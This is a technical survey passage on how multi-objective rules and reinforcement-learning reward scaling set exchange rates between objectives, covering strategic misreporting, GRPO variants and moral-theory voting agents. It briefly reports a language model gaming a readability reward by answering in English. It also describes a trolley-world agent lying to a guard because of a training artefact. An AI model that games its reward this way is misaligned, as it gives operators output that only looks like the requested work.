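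The incentive to misreport is much stronger when the rare decision has the higher stakes. If the true stakes are 1 in the common decision and 3 in the rare one, the best report is 1.8 and 0.6, which does 67 per cent better than an honest report. A supplier whose objective is mostly about catastrophes, and who knows that the agent will rarely be able to affect them, should therefore understate how much they matter and overstate how much everyday matters do.

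Ecoffet and Lehman reduce the gap between *p* and *q* by averaging over the situations their software agent encounters, instead of using a fixed prior. But the exchange rate between objectives can then change whenever the agent's behaviour does.

Honesty also stops being best, even when *p* and *q* are equal, if the agent averages standard deviations instead of variances. Doubling the reported stake in a decision then doubles both the supplier's benefit from it and the amount it adds to the average, so the supplier does best by claiming to care only about the decision with the most benefit relative to that amount. With true stakes of 3 and 1 and equally likely decisions, this lie gives the supplier 20 per cent more benefit than honesty. Averaging the range, MADAM or MD over decisions creates the same incentive. Resistance to misreporting therefore favours the voting-power argument for variance,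 which averages variances, over the distance argument.

### Front-runners and options out of the running

The covariance formula counts every pair of options equally because the supplier considers every pair equally likely to be nearly tied for first place. A supplier who knows which near-ties are likely should concentrate on those pairs. The following table again uses true scores of 10, 7, 1 and 0 and assumes that the supplier's influence is small. In one case, the supplier knows that the only possible near-tie is between the second and third options. In the other, the fourth option has no chance of coming first, and each pair of the other three is equally likely to be nearly tied. The rule still includes the fourth option when setting the scale.

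| Rule | Advantage of lying, no information | Second and third options are front-runners | Fourth option has no chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 16% | 67% | 19% |
| Variance | none | 96% | 28% |
| MADAM | 28% | 167% | 90% |
| MD | 4% | 100% | 43% |
| Maximum to mean | 43% | 267% | 162% |
| Mean to minimum | 43% | 200% | 71% |
| Borda | none | 200% | 56% |

Range normalisation is the least exploitable rule in both cases where the supplier knows something. The true gap between the front-runners was already 60 per cent of the range, and a supplier can only exaggerate it to the full range. Under the Borda rule, a supplier can triple the gap by ranking one front-runner first and the other last. Under variance normalisation, a supplier can score all the other options at the mean, so that the two front-runners account for all the variance.

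Variance and Borda are therefore the best rules against a supplier with no information, but they may not be the best once the supplier has a little. Front-runners are common in practice, and an agent that makes similar decisions every day reveals which options usually come close to winning, so its suppliers may learn more than the symmetric case assumes.

### A disaster that everyone opposes

If every objective ranks an option last, it has no chance of winning, and a supplier who knows this can exploit it without knowing anything else about the other objectives. Suppose the fourth option in the example is a disaster worth −100 instead of 0. An honest supplier uses most of the permitted spread to oppose it, although the other objectives would keep it from winning anyway. By scoring the disaster no lower than the other options, the supplier can increase the objective's influence over the remaining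 three about thirteenfold under range normalisation and fourteenfold under variance normalisation.

If all suppliers do this, they may remove the opposition that each was relying on. Suppose three objectives have equal weight and rank the ordinary options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each objective scores its first option 10, its second 1, its third 0 and the disaster −100. Under the Borda rule, honest rankings give each ordinary option 6 points and the disaster none.

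A supplier who thinks the disaster cannot win should rank it second. This leaves their favourite with 3 points and reduces the other two ordinary options to 1 and 0. If the other two suppliers are honest, the lie makes the favourite more likely to win. But if all three lie this way, each ordinary option gets 4 points and the disaster gets 6, so the disaster wins.

Variance normalisation is less dangerous here. The corresponding lie is to score the disaster at the mean of the ordinary options, so the disaster's total cannot exceed the highest total among the ordinary options, though in this symmetric case all four options tie. Under range normalisation, a supplier can score the favourite 1 and everything else 0, which leaves the disaster at the bottom without losing any influence over the ordinary options.

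Economists have also studied ranked rules for voters who expect others to have preferences similar to their own. In *Correction to "Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs"*, Bose and Roy (2022) give a counterexample to a 2015 theorem about which rules keep such voters honest even if their beliefs change slightly, and prove a corrected condition.

### When one objective has a large weight

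A single agent often has only two or three objectives, so most of them have a larger weight than the derivation allows. With a larger weight, a report can change the outcome even without a near-tie between the options, and the supplier can gain by lying under variance normalisation even if they know nothing about how the options score on the other objective.

Suppose one objective has 55 per cent of the weight and scores three options 10, 9 and 0. Another has the remaining 45 per cent and scores them 10, 5 and 0, in an order that the first objective's supplier doesn't know. All six orders are equally likely. If this supplier reports honestly, the agent chooses the first option in three of the six cases and the second in the other three, so the chosen option's average score on the first objective is 9.5. If the supplier reports 10, 5 and 0 instead, the agent chooses the first option in five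 cases and the second in one, and the average true score rises to 9.83.

The lie works because the true scores put the first two options close together. If the supplier reports honestly, the other objective mostly decides between those two, and the supplier uses most of its influence against the third option, which is more than it needs to rule that option out. With 55 per cent of the weight, it can report a wider gap between the first two options and less opposition to the third, and still never get the third.

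## How reinforcement learning scales several rewards

Engineers who train agents with several rewards also have to put them on one scale, and their methods often match rules from philosophy and voting theory. But they often choose a scale to make training run smoothly, and may not notice that it also changes how much each objective counts relative to the others.

In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy to raise its return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting a little less. With several objectives, each policy has an expected return on each one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The returns of the Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front.

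The simplest way to choose among these policies is to multiply each reward by a weight, add the results and train the agent on the total. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang et al., 2020) mentions a vacuuming robot that earns reward for each square foot it cleans and pays a penalty for each kilowatt-hour it uses. Suppose a thorough policy cleans 400 square feet with 0.5 kilowatt-hours, and a quick one cleans 300 with 0.3. With both weights set to 1, the thorough policy scores 399.5 and the quick one 299.7. If the designer measures energy in watt-hours instead and keeps the same weights, the thorough policy scores −100 and the quick one 0, so the quick policy ranks higher.

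A weighted sum also has trouble finding policies where the Pareto front curves inwards, as Kanazawa and Gupta (2023) point out in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If three policies have returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), all three are Pareto-optimal, but no choice of weights selects the third.

Recent systems often train one policy for many combinations of weights. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller that takes the weights as an input, so a user can ask for more speed or less energy use after training. The weights add up to 1, but setting both to 0.5 gives the two objectives equal priority only if their returns are on comparable scales.

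### Two reasons to rescale

One reason to rescale rewards is to keep learning stable. A neural network learns from its prediction errors, and larger rewards produce larger errors. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found in *Return-based Scaling* that the training loss, a measure of these errors, could differ by ten orders of magnitude between Atari games and change greatly during training on a single game. The other reason is to give the weight on each reward a clear meaning, so that designers don't have to find the weights by trial and error.

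Rescaling a single reward to stabilise training doesn't affect which policy is best. But when an agent has several rewards, rescaling each one changes their relative weights, and therefore how the agent trades one off against another, even if the engineer only meant to stabilise training.

In 2016, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced adaptive target scaling, which continually rescales the values a network learns to predict. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write that when one agent learns several tasks, the purpose of this method is to give all the tasks equal importance.

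Schaul and colleagues wanted only to make learning easier. They divided the network's errors by *σ*, where

*σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E(G²)*

Here *R* is the reward, *G* the return and *γ* the discount factor for later rewards, which drops to zero at the end of an episode. Simpler measures failed in their examples. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the standard deviation of the rewards unchanged but can greatly change the returns. The standard deviation of the returns doesn't reflect whether they change smoothly or in sudden jumps, which affects how hard they are to predict.

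Rescaling errors instead of rewards let the network keep predicting returns in their original units. In one experiment, the network had ten outputs, each with its own scale, for different discounts and versions of the reward. A separate procedure used the original game score to choose which output controlled the agent, so the scaling affected how the network learned but not what counted as success.

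### Matching practice to the philosophical rules

Kanazawa and Gupta trained one network to represent many policies. In each round, they ran a batch of these policies and rescaled the returns on each objective in one of three ways. They divided by the standard deviation, by the gap between the highest and lowest return, or by the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the returns. The first is variance normalisation and the second is range normalisation, with the best and worst returns estimated from the current batch. (Estimating a range from experience creates incentives of its own, because new discoveries can change it.)

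Scaling by the interquartile range does not exactly match any of the earlier rules. It subtracts the median, as MADAM normalisation does, but measures spread using only the middle half of the values. Kanazawa and Gupta found it the most useful because it stays stable when a robot's fall brings a large negative reward.

This stability doesn't reduce the influence of the fall itself. Suppose ten of a hundred policies crash and score −100, while the others are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A crash is about 105 points worse than the average of the others. Dividing this gap by the range gives 0.95, by the standard deviation 3.3 and by the interquartile range about 19. The crashes don't widen the middle half of the returns, so they don't shrink the objective's scale, but the agent still counts them in full when it compares policies.

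If more than three-quarters of the policies have the same return, the interquartile range can be zero. Kanazawa and Gupta note that the standard deviation can also become very small when most policies cluster around one solution, and that dividing by the gap between the highest and lowest return is more stable in that case.

Another practice is to divide by an expert's return. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns a reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then divides it by the absolute return of a policy that imitates the expert. This resembles maximum-to-mean scaling, with the expert in place of the best policy and a return of zero in place of the average. The method therefore depends on an arbitrary zero point. If an expert earns 20 points over 50 steps, adding one point to every step raises the return to 70 and reduces the reward's influence to two-sevenths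 of what it was, even though the addition changes no preference in episodes of fixed length.

After rescaling the rewards, Peschl and colleagues settle the trade-off between them by asking someone to compare pairs of behaviours and learning the weights from the answers. The rescaling keeps a single answer from ruling out too many possible weights. In a small simulation of a burning room, 25 answers were enough for the agent to learn to save everyone first and then use the fire extinguisher.

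| Engineering practice | Closest rule | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | Variance | The current batch |
| Divide by highest minus lowest return | Range | The current batch |
| Subtract the median, divide by the interquartile range | MADAM, but without the extremes | The current batch |
| Divide by an expert's return | Maximum to mean, with zero as the mean | The expert's policy |

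### Limiting how far each objective moves the policy

Abdolmaleki and colleagues took a different approach in MO-MPO, a 2020 algorithm that never adds rewards. For each objective *k*, the algorithm first finds new action probabilities that would improve the expected return on that objective:

*qₖ(a) ∝ π(a) × e^(Qₖ(a)/ηₖ)*

Here *π(a)* is the current probability of action *a*, and *Qₖ(a)* is the expected return on objective *k* after taking it. *ηₖ* controls how far the probabilities move. The algorithm sets *ηₖ* so that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, stays within a limit *εₖ* on average. The agent then fits a single policy to the distributions for all the objectives.

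Multiplying an objective's rewards by ten makes *ηₖ* ten times as large, so the new probabilities stay the same. A designer sets priorities with the limits instead of with weights on rewards. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated and real robots, and it did better than training on weighted sums.

For small limits, this is a form of variance normalisation. The divergence is approximately the variance of *Qₖ* divided by 2*ηₖ*², so *ηₖ* is approximately the standard deviation divided by √(2*εₖ*). Fitting one policy to all the distributions amounts to adding the objectives after dividing each by its standard deviation and multiplying it by √(2*εₖ*). Quadrupling an objective's limit therefore doubles its influence. The algorithm averages variances over situations, as in the voting-power argument, rather than standard deviations.

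### Adding the rewards before standardising

Many developers of language models now use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, each of which gets a reward. The algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

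When there are several rewards, the standard method is to add them first. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, describes a plain or weighted sum. The algorithm then standardises the total:

*advantage = (total reward − group mean of totals) / standard deviation of totals*

All the rewards are divided by the same number, so they keep their original proportions. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are independent, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. If two rewards have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the total has a standard deviation of √101, or about 10.05. The correlations are then 0.995 and 0.0995, so the model learns almost entirely from the first reward.

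A negative correlation between the rewards can make this worse. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.2, the second reward's correlation with the advantage is about −0.10. Responses that score higher on the second reward then tend to have lower advantages, so training slightly discourages them.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes another problem, caused by a strong negative correlation between rewards. If two rewards nearly cancel out, their total hardly varies, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation can magnify noise into large advantages.

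Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This leaves the proportions between the rewards unchanged, so it doesn't correct their unequal influence.

### Standardising each reward first

MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues published in September 2025, instead normalises each reward before adding them together. It subtracts each reward's group mean and divides by its standard deviation. This is variance normalisation with equal weights, using the responses to one prompt as the reference set, so changing a reward's units no longer affects the result.

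If *K* rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√*K* with the advantage, or about 0.71 for two rewards. With more than two rewards, correlations between them can make their influence unequal. For example, if two of three rewards are identical and the third is independent, Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.89 for each copy and only 0.45 for the third reward. Standardising removes the effect of a reward's units, but an objective counted twice still has more influence.

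Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a simple choice between 50 actions, with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found good actions faster than GRPO and Dr. GRPO. But the rewards had the same underlying ranking of the actions and differed mainly in their noise, so the test involved no real trade-off. The test showed that dividing each reward by its standard deviation helps when the most variable reward is also the noisiest.

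In the translation experiments, models learned to translate English into Japanese with two conflicting rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. A separate language model then compared their translations with the original model's, taking both qualities into account. The table shows the results for two of the three trained models.

| Model and method | Preferred to original model | Readability | Accuracy |
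|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, original | 50% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 66.0% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Sarashina, Dr. GRPO | 68.4% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 76.8% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Llama, original | 50% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama, GRPO | 35.6% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Llama, Dr. GRPO | 42.6% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 68.8% | 0.69 | 0.66 |

After GRPO training, the Llama model sometimes raised its readability score by answering in simple English. It also did this when translating into Chinese, where 68.7 per cent of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO training.

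When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for using the wrong language, these figures fell to 1.2 and 0.6 per cent. The judge then preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's in 71.5 per cent of cases, and preferred the MO-GRPO model's to the original's in 74.0 per cent. Fixing the reward therefore removed most of MO-GRPO's advantage. Equalising the scales had limited the damage from a flawed reward, which is useful when nobody has noticed the flaw.

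In a third task, one reward measured the quality of answers to instructions and the other measured how closely their length matched a reference answer's. GRPO raised the Llama model's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome because both rewards matter, but someone who cared mainly about quality would prefer the GRPO result.

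### GDPO and the rewards it separates

In January 2026, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues) proposed standardising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together, as MO-GRPO does, but for a different reason. It allows the rewards to be weighted, then standardises the sums across all prompts in a training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

One concern with GRPO is that it can give different results the same advantages. Suppose two responses each take two tests, and each test gives a reward of 0 or 1. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response passes both tests, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. Before its final step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

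Another of their examples doesn't work as they describe. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. They expect GDPO to give nonzero advantages. But the two sets of standardised scores are opposites, so with equal weights GDPO's advantages are also zero.

*BalCapRL* (2026) argues more generally that adding raw rewards discards information about trade-offs, because responses with the same total become indistinguishable. This is true, but GDPO also computes a weighted sum within each group, so other combinations of rewards tie instead. These ties are better only if GDPO's exchange rate between rewards is better than the one implied by adding raw rewards.

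The rate at which one reward trades off against another can differ from one prompt to the next. Suppose 8 of 16 responses to a prompt are correct and 15 have the right format, and the designer gives correctness twice the weight of format. With raw rewards, a correct response in the wrong format scores 2 and an incorrect one in the right format scores 1. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for format. After standardising, correctness is worth 2/0.5 = 4 and format is worth 1/0.24, or about 4.1, so the incorrect response scores higher. If all 16 responses had the right format, the format reward would have no effect.

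In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. They trained small models to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. With GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2 per cent accuracy and used the right format 76.3 per cent of the time. With GDPO, those figures were 32.8 and 80.7 per cent. Without division by any standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

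They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a reward for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). Before training, the model's accuracy on problems from the AIME competition was 55.4 per cent, and 85.6 per cent of its answers were over the limit. Training with GRPO reduced these figures to 50.2 and 2.1 per cent, and training with GDPO reduced them to 53.1 and 0.2 per cent.

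Putting the rewards on equal scales did not give their weights the expected effect. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference with either method, because the model quickly learned to write short answers and neglected the harder goal of correctness. Liu and colleagues got a better result by rewarding short answers only when they were also correct. With this conditional reward, GDPO reached 57.7 per cent accuracy, and 12.3 per cent of answers exceeded the length limit.

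Other researchers applied GDPO to molecular design, in *C-MORAL* (2026), and to question answering with a search engine, in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator on only a preference score or only a checklist of required details made it worse on the other, while combining the two with GDPO improved both.

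*What Broke & Why* (2026) is less favourable. It logs four attempts to use variants of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler method that used a single combined reward. It attributes the first failure to standardising five rewards, which diluted the signal for correctness, and recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct responses. Since one of the other attempts crashed and another ran out of memory, the logs are weak evidence against the method itself. But the formula for MO-GRPO does predict dilution, because with five uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, correctness has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage.

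Some developers use ranks instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, which discards the size of each reward and keeps only the order of the responses. In its simplest form, it assigns evenly spaced scores from worst to best, as the Borda rule does. The argument is that a reward model learns from comparisons, so only its ranking can be trusted. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) also uses ranks, because dividing by a standard deviation doesn't make extreme rewards any less extreme relative to the rest. Kanazawa and Gupta had rejected ranks because they jump when a policy changes slightly, which makes learning less smooth.

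### Keeping the designer's ratios

Letting rewards keep their relative sizes, which Ichihara and colleagues treat as a fault, can also be a deliberate choice. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), Munn, Tidd and colleagues trained robots with some rewards for completing a task and others for moving smoothly or saving energy. They point out that standardising each reward separately would erase the relative sizes the designer had chosen. They therefore centre each reward's advantage and divide them all by the standard deviation of the total, which is the same division GRPO uses.

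They deal with conflicts at a later step. The algorithm calculates separately how each reward would change the policy. If the change for smooth movement conflicts with the change for the task, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of the smoothness change and leaves the task change as it is. Across 13 simulated robot tasks, performance was 4.6 per cent better on average than with the usual method, and the gains were larger where the rewards conflicted more. The usual method also adds the rewards in the designer's proportions, so this result supports the method of resolving conflicts but doesn't test the choice of scale.

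*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the designer's weighted total. It changes only the number that GRPO divides by, replacing the total's standard deviation with a figure based on the correlations between the rewards. All responses to a prompt share this number, so the change affects only how strongly each prompt influences training, not the ranking of its responses or the exchange rate between rewards.

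Hu and colleagues trained four coding models with seven rewards each. The largest model's average pass rate over four benchmarks was 47.3 per cent with GRPO, 48.9 with GDPO and 51.5 with CorrGRPO. On the three smaller models, GRPO and GDPO scored within 0.2 points of each other, and CorrGRPO scored 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than GRPO. At least in this setting, better results did not require changing the exchange rate between rewards.

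The disagreement is largely about whether the rewards' original scales are meaningful. An engineer who sets a small penalty for jerky movement has chosen how much smoothness matters relative to the other objectives, and standardising discards that choice. But the scores of two separately trained reward models may have no meaningful ratio, in which case keeping their original scales would weight the objectives arbitrarily. A designer can still add weights after standardising, but each weight then applies to one standard deviation of the reward under the model's current behaviour instead of a fixed amount of the objective.

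### A scale that moves as the agent learns

Most of these methods use the current policy's outputs as the reference set. GRPO and its variants sample a new set for every prompt, so this is narrow normalisation, and the scale also shifts as the policy improves. Suppose a robot crashes in 10 per cent of its attempts and later in only 1 per cent. The standard deviation of a reward for not crashing falls from 0.3 to about 0.1, so avoiding a crash counts three times as much relative to a reward whose spread has not changed.

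This may be desirable when the failures are crashes, but it also gives more weight to the last few failures on a trivial objective. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) counteracts this by adding a factor to GDPO that shifts weight away from objectives the model has already mastered.

One can also fix the scale in advance. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation from the model's behaviour before this stage of training and keeps them constant, because the statistics change rapidly in early training. Ichihara and colleagues tried something similar with estimates from an older set of translations. This avoided the collapse into English and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO, which suggests that having a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for each prompt. But they warn that such estimates may not suit other kinds of text.

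A fixed scale resembles the fundamental prior in broad normalisation, except that the starting model's behaviour replaces the prior. It keeps the exchange rate between rewards constant, whereas under a moving scale the rate changes with the agent's policy. Suppose policy P earns one reward in 5 per cent of attempts and a second in 50 per cent, while policy Q has these rates reversed. Under P, the first reward has a standard deviation of 0.22 and the second 0.5. Switching to Q therefore appears to gain 0.45/0.22, or about 2.1 units, on the first reward and to lose 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 on the second. Under Q, the same calculation favours switching to P. An agent that can mix the two policies will move towards an equal mixture.

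If the rates are 95 and 50 per cent instead, each policy looks better than the other by its own scale, so an agent that starts with P keeps P, and one that starts with Q keeps Q. The two agents have the same rewards and weights but settle on different trade-offs only because they started with different policies.

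## Moral theories voting inside a learning agent

Unlike most of the engineers in the previous section, Ecoffet and Lehman set out to apply a rule from moral philosophy. In a 2020 study, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021, they adapted variance voting to reinforcement learning and compared it with a new method in which the moral theories compete for control of the agent.

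This early work tests agents that move up, down, left or right in tiny grid worlds based on the trolley problem. Each training run took less than a day on one processor. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant only once, so their results are better evidence of how the methods behave in principle than of how reliably they work.

### When an option is a sequence of actions

In MacAskill's framework for moral uncertainty, an option corresponds to a possible world. A learning agent can only choose small actions one at a time, and the value of each depends on what the agent does next.

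Ecoffet and Lehman therefore score actions by their expected future value. For theory *i*, *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the total choice-worthiness to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy. With *k* actions available and a mean value of *μᵢ(s)* over those actions, the theory's vote is

*Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ*

where

*σᵢ² = average over visited states of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²*

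The agent multiplies each vote by the credence in the theory and takes the action with the highest total. (A tiny constant added to the variance prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent everywhere.)

In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman's conference slides, a theory with 20 per cent credence gives doing nothing a value of 1 and switching the trolley a value of −2. A theory with 80 per cent credence gives them values of 0 and 1. The theories' standard deviations are 2 and 1, so their votes for doing nothing are 0.75 and −0.5. The credence-weighted total is 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the agent switches. The first theory's values have a standard deviation of 1.5 in this state alone, but the agent divides by 2 because it uses an average that also covers other states.

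This is a form of broad normalisation because it uses one standard deviation for all states. While the standard deviations stay fixed, each theory has a constant weight. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 that learning the theories' values separately is then equivalent to learning from a single weighted sum of their rewards. If training succeeds, the agent therefore avoids the plans that Gustafsson warned about, which are worse on every theory than some available alternative.

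The agent can also adjust to new credences without retraining. Ecoffet and Lehman vary the credences during training and give them to the networks as an input. The credences affect the policy, and the policy affects which states the agent visits, so another network learns to predict each theory's variance from the credences.

### The illusion of control

Each theory's action values must be based on the agent's joint policy, which is the compromise between all the theories. Q-learning, a standard training method, instead calculates values as if the agent will take the best action at every later step. If each theory has its own Q-learner, each learner calculates values as if its own theory will control all those steps. Russell and Zimdars called this the "illusion of control".

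Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate it with a trolley problem in which a guard protects a large man. The agent can stop the trolley by pushing the man onto the track, but it must first lie to the guard. Suppose there are five people on the track, deontology scores the lie at −0.5 and the push at −4, and the theories' weights after normalisation are 0.4 for utilitarianism and 0.6 for deontology.

| Plan | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Weighted total |
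|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Lie, then don't push | −5 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| Lie, then push | −1 | −4.5 | −3.1 |

The agent should do nothing. But the utilitarian Q-learner values the lie at −1, assuming that a push will follow, while the deontological one values it at −0.5, assuming that no push will follow. The weighted total for lying is then −0.7, so the agent lies. At the next step, deontology outweighs utilitarianism and the agent doesn't push. The result is no better than doing nothing on either theory and worse on one.

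To avoid this, Ecoffet and Lehman train each theory's network towards the target

*Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′)*

where *Wᵢ* is the immediate choice-worthiness, *s′* is the next state, *γᵢ* discounts later value and *a′* is the action that the joint policy actually takes next. This is a version of a method called SARSA. It removed the illusion in their experiment, apart from rare errors near the point where the decision changes. Abdolmaleki and colleagues take the same precaution in MO-MPO by evaluating every objective under the agent's current policy.

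### Votes on a budget

Variance voting calculates the votes from the theories' values. Nash voting instead trains a separate neural network for each theory to cast the votes that best advance that theory. Every network starts an episode with the same budget. At each step it can vote for or against every action, and the absolute size of its votes is deducted from its budget. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can do better by changing only its own strategy.

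Suppose the two theories from the slides have budgets of 3.5 and 2.1 left. The first casts 1 vote for doing nothing and 2 against switching, using 3 of its budget. The second casts half a vote against doing nothing and 1 for switching, using 1.5. After the votes are weighted by credence, doing nothing has a total of −0.2 and switching has 0.4, so the agent switches. The theories have 0.5 and 0.6 left for the rest of the episode.

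Ecoffet and Lehman weight the votes by credence, rather than the budgets, because weighting the budgets can make the result depend on how one counts theories. Suppose casting n votes uses n² of a theory's budget, and the budgets are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. In a single decision, utilitarianism can cast √0.6, or about 0.77 votes, and deontology about 0.63. If the designer then splits deontology into two versions with the same preferences and a budget of 0.2 each, they can cast about 0.89 votes between them, and deontology wins.

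Nash voting becomes variance voting if the voters can no longer distort their theories' preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman require each vote to equal the theory's true value for the action, minus one number and then divided by another, both chosen by the voter. The square of each vote counts against the voter's budget. Subtracting the same number from every vote doesn't affect which action wins, so the voter subtracts the mean, which uses the least budget. It then makes the votes as large as its budget allows by dividing by the square root of the average variance. The derivation assumes that the agent visits the same states however the theories vote. This is a strong simplification, because votes normally affect where the agent goes next.

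### Stakes and compromise

In the classic trolley problem, the agent either diverts the trolley towards one person or lets it hit *X* people, where *X* varied between 1 and 10 in training. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, regardless of *X*. There was only one decision to make, so each network's best strategy was to spend its whole budget on it.

The agent became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes when it faced two trolley problems in a row with a single budget of votes. When few people were at risk in the first problem, it saved votes for the second, where more people might be at risk.

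Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes even with one problem, but only because it averages the variance over many values of *X*. If it rescaled the scores for each trolley problem separately, the theory with more credence would always win here too. As a rough estimate, if we treat the problem as a single choice, the standard deviation averaged over *X* is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, so an agent with equal credence in both diverts the trolley when *X* is above about 6.2.

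The double trolley problem adds a possible compromise. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman use "altered deontology" only in training, and it is not a serious moral theory.

| | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
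| Altered deontology | −1 | −4 | 0 |

Diverting is the second-best option under both main theories when *X* is above 2. Variance voting selected it over a wide range of credences, and more often as *X* rose. In a one-choice calculation with *X* at 5, diverting wins when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 31 and 80 per cent.

Under Nash voting, the agent almost never diverted the trolley. A theory with 55 per cent credence can put its whole budget on its favourite action, and the remaining 45 per cent cannot outvote it. This misreporting is informed, because each network learns during training exactly what its opponent will do.

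To test this explanation, Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks without any input identifying the opposing theory. In each episode, each network represented a theory chosen at random from utilitarianism, deontology and altered deontology. In tests of utilitarianism against deontology, the agent then sometimes diverted the trolley. Hiding the opposing theory therefore restored some compromise, though less than variance voting produced.

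The covariance argument about uninformed misreporting suggests how this could happen. When each vote uses up budget equal to its absolute size, a voter with no information and little influence should put its whole budget on the action furthest from its average. For *X* above 3, the utilitarian voter therefore votes against doing nothing and the deontological voter votes against pushing. Diverting wins because neither votes against it. The trained networks had more influence than the argument assumes, so it can only partly explain their behaviour.

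When Ecoffet and Lehman charged the square of each vote instead, the agent also diverted the trolley at nearly equal credences. They attribute this to unstable training, partly because the same version chose the pointless lie in the guard problem. Another reason may be that, with three actions and quadratic charges, a theory needs about 54 per cent of the credence to guarantee its favourite in a single vote, so neither theory is guaranteed to win when credences are closer than that.

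### The button nobody presses

The doomsday experiment adds a button to the classic trolley problem. Pressing it harms a large number of people, and both theories rank that option last.

| | Divert towards one person | Do nothing | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −*X* | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent never pressed the button, but under variance voting the button's presence often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The button increases the spread of both theories' scores, but it increases utilitarianism's much more. The figures below treat the problem as one choice and average over *X*.

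| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation without the button | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation with the button | 140 | 4.5 |
| Increase | 54-fold | 9-fold |

The agent divides by these numbers, so utilitarianism loses about five-sixths of its influence relative to deontology. With eight people on the track, the agent needs about 43 per cent credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley when there is no button, and about 82 per cent when there is one.

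Range normalisation has the same problem, since the button increases the average utilitarian range 66-fold and the deontological range tenfold. The Borda rule is unaffected in this case because the button ranks last under both theories and leaves a gap of one point between the other two options. But with only those two options in contention, the Borda result also doesn't depend on how many people are on the track.

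Removing the button from the calculation would work here, because pressing it is worse than another option on every theory. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this stops working if the agent gives even a little credence to a third theory that favours pressing the button.

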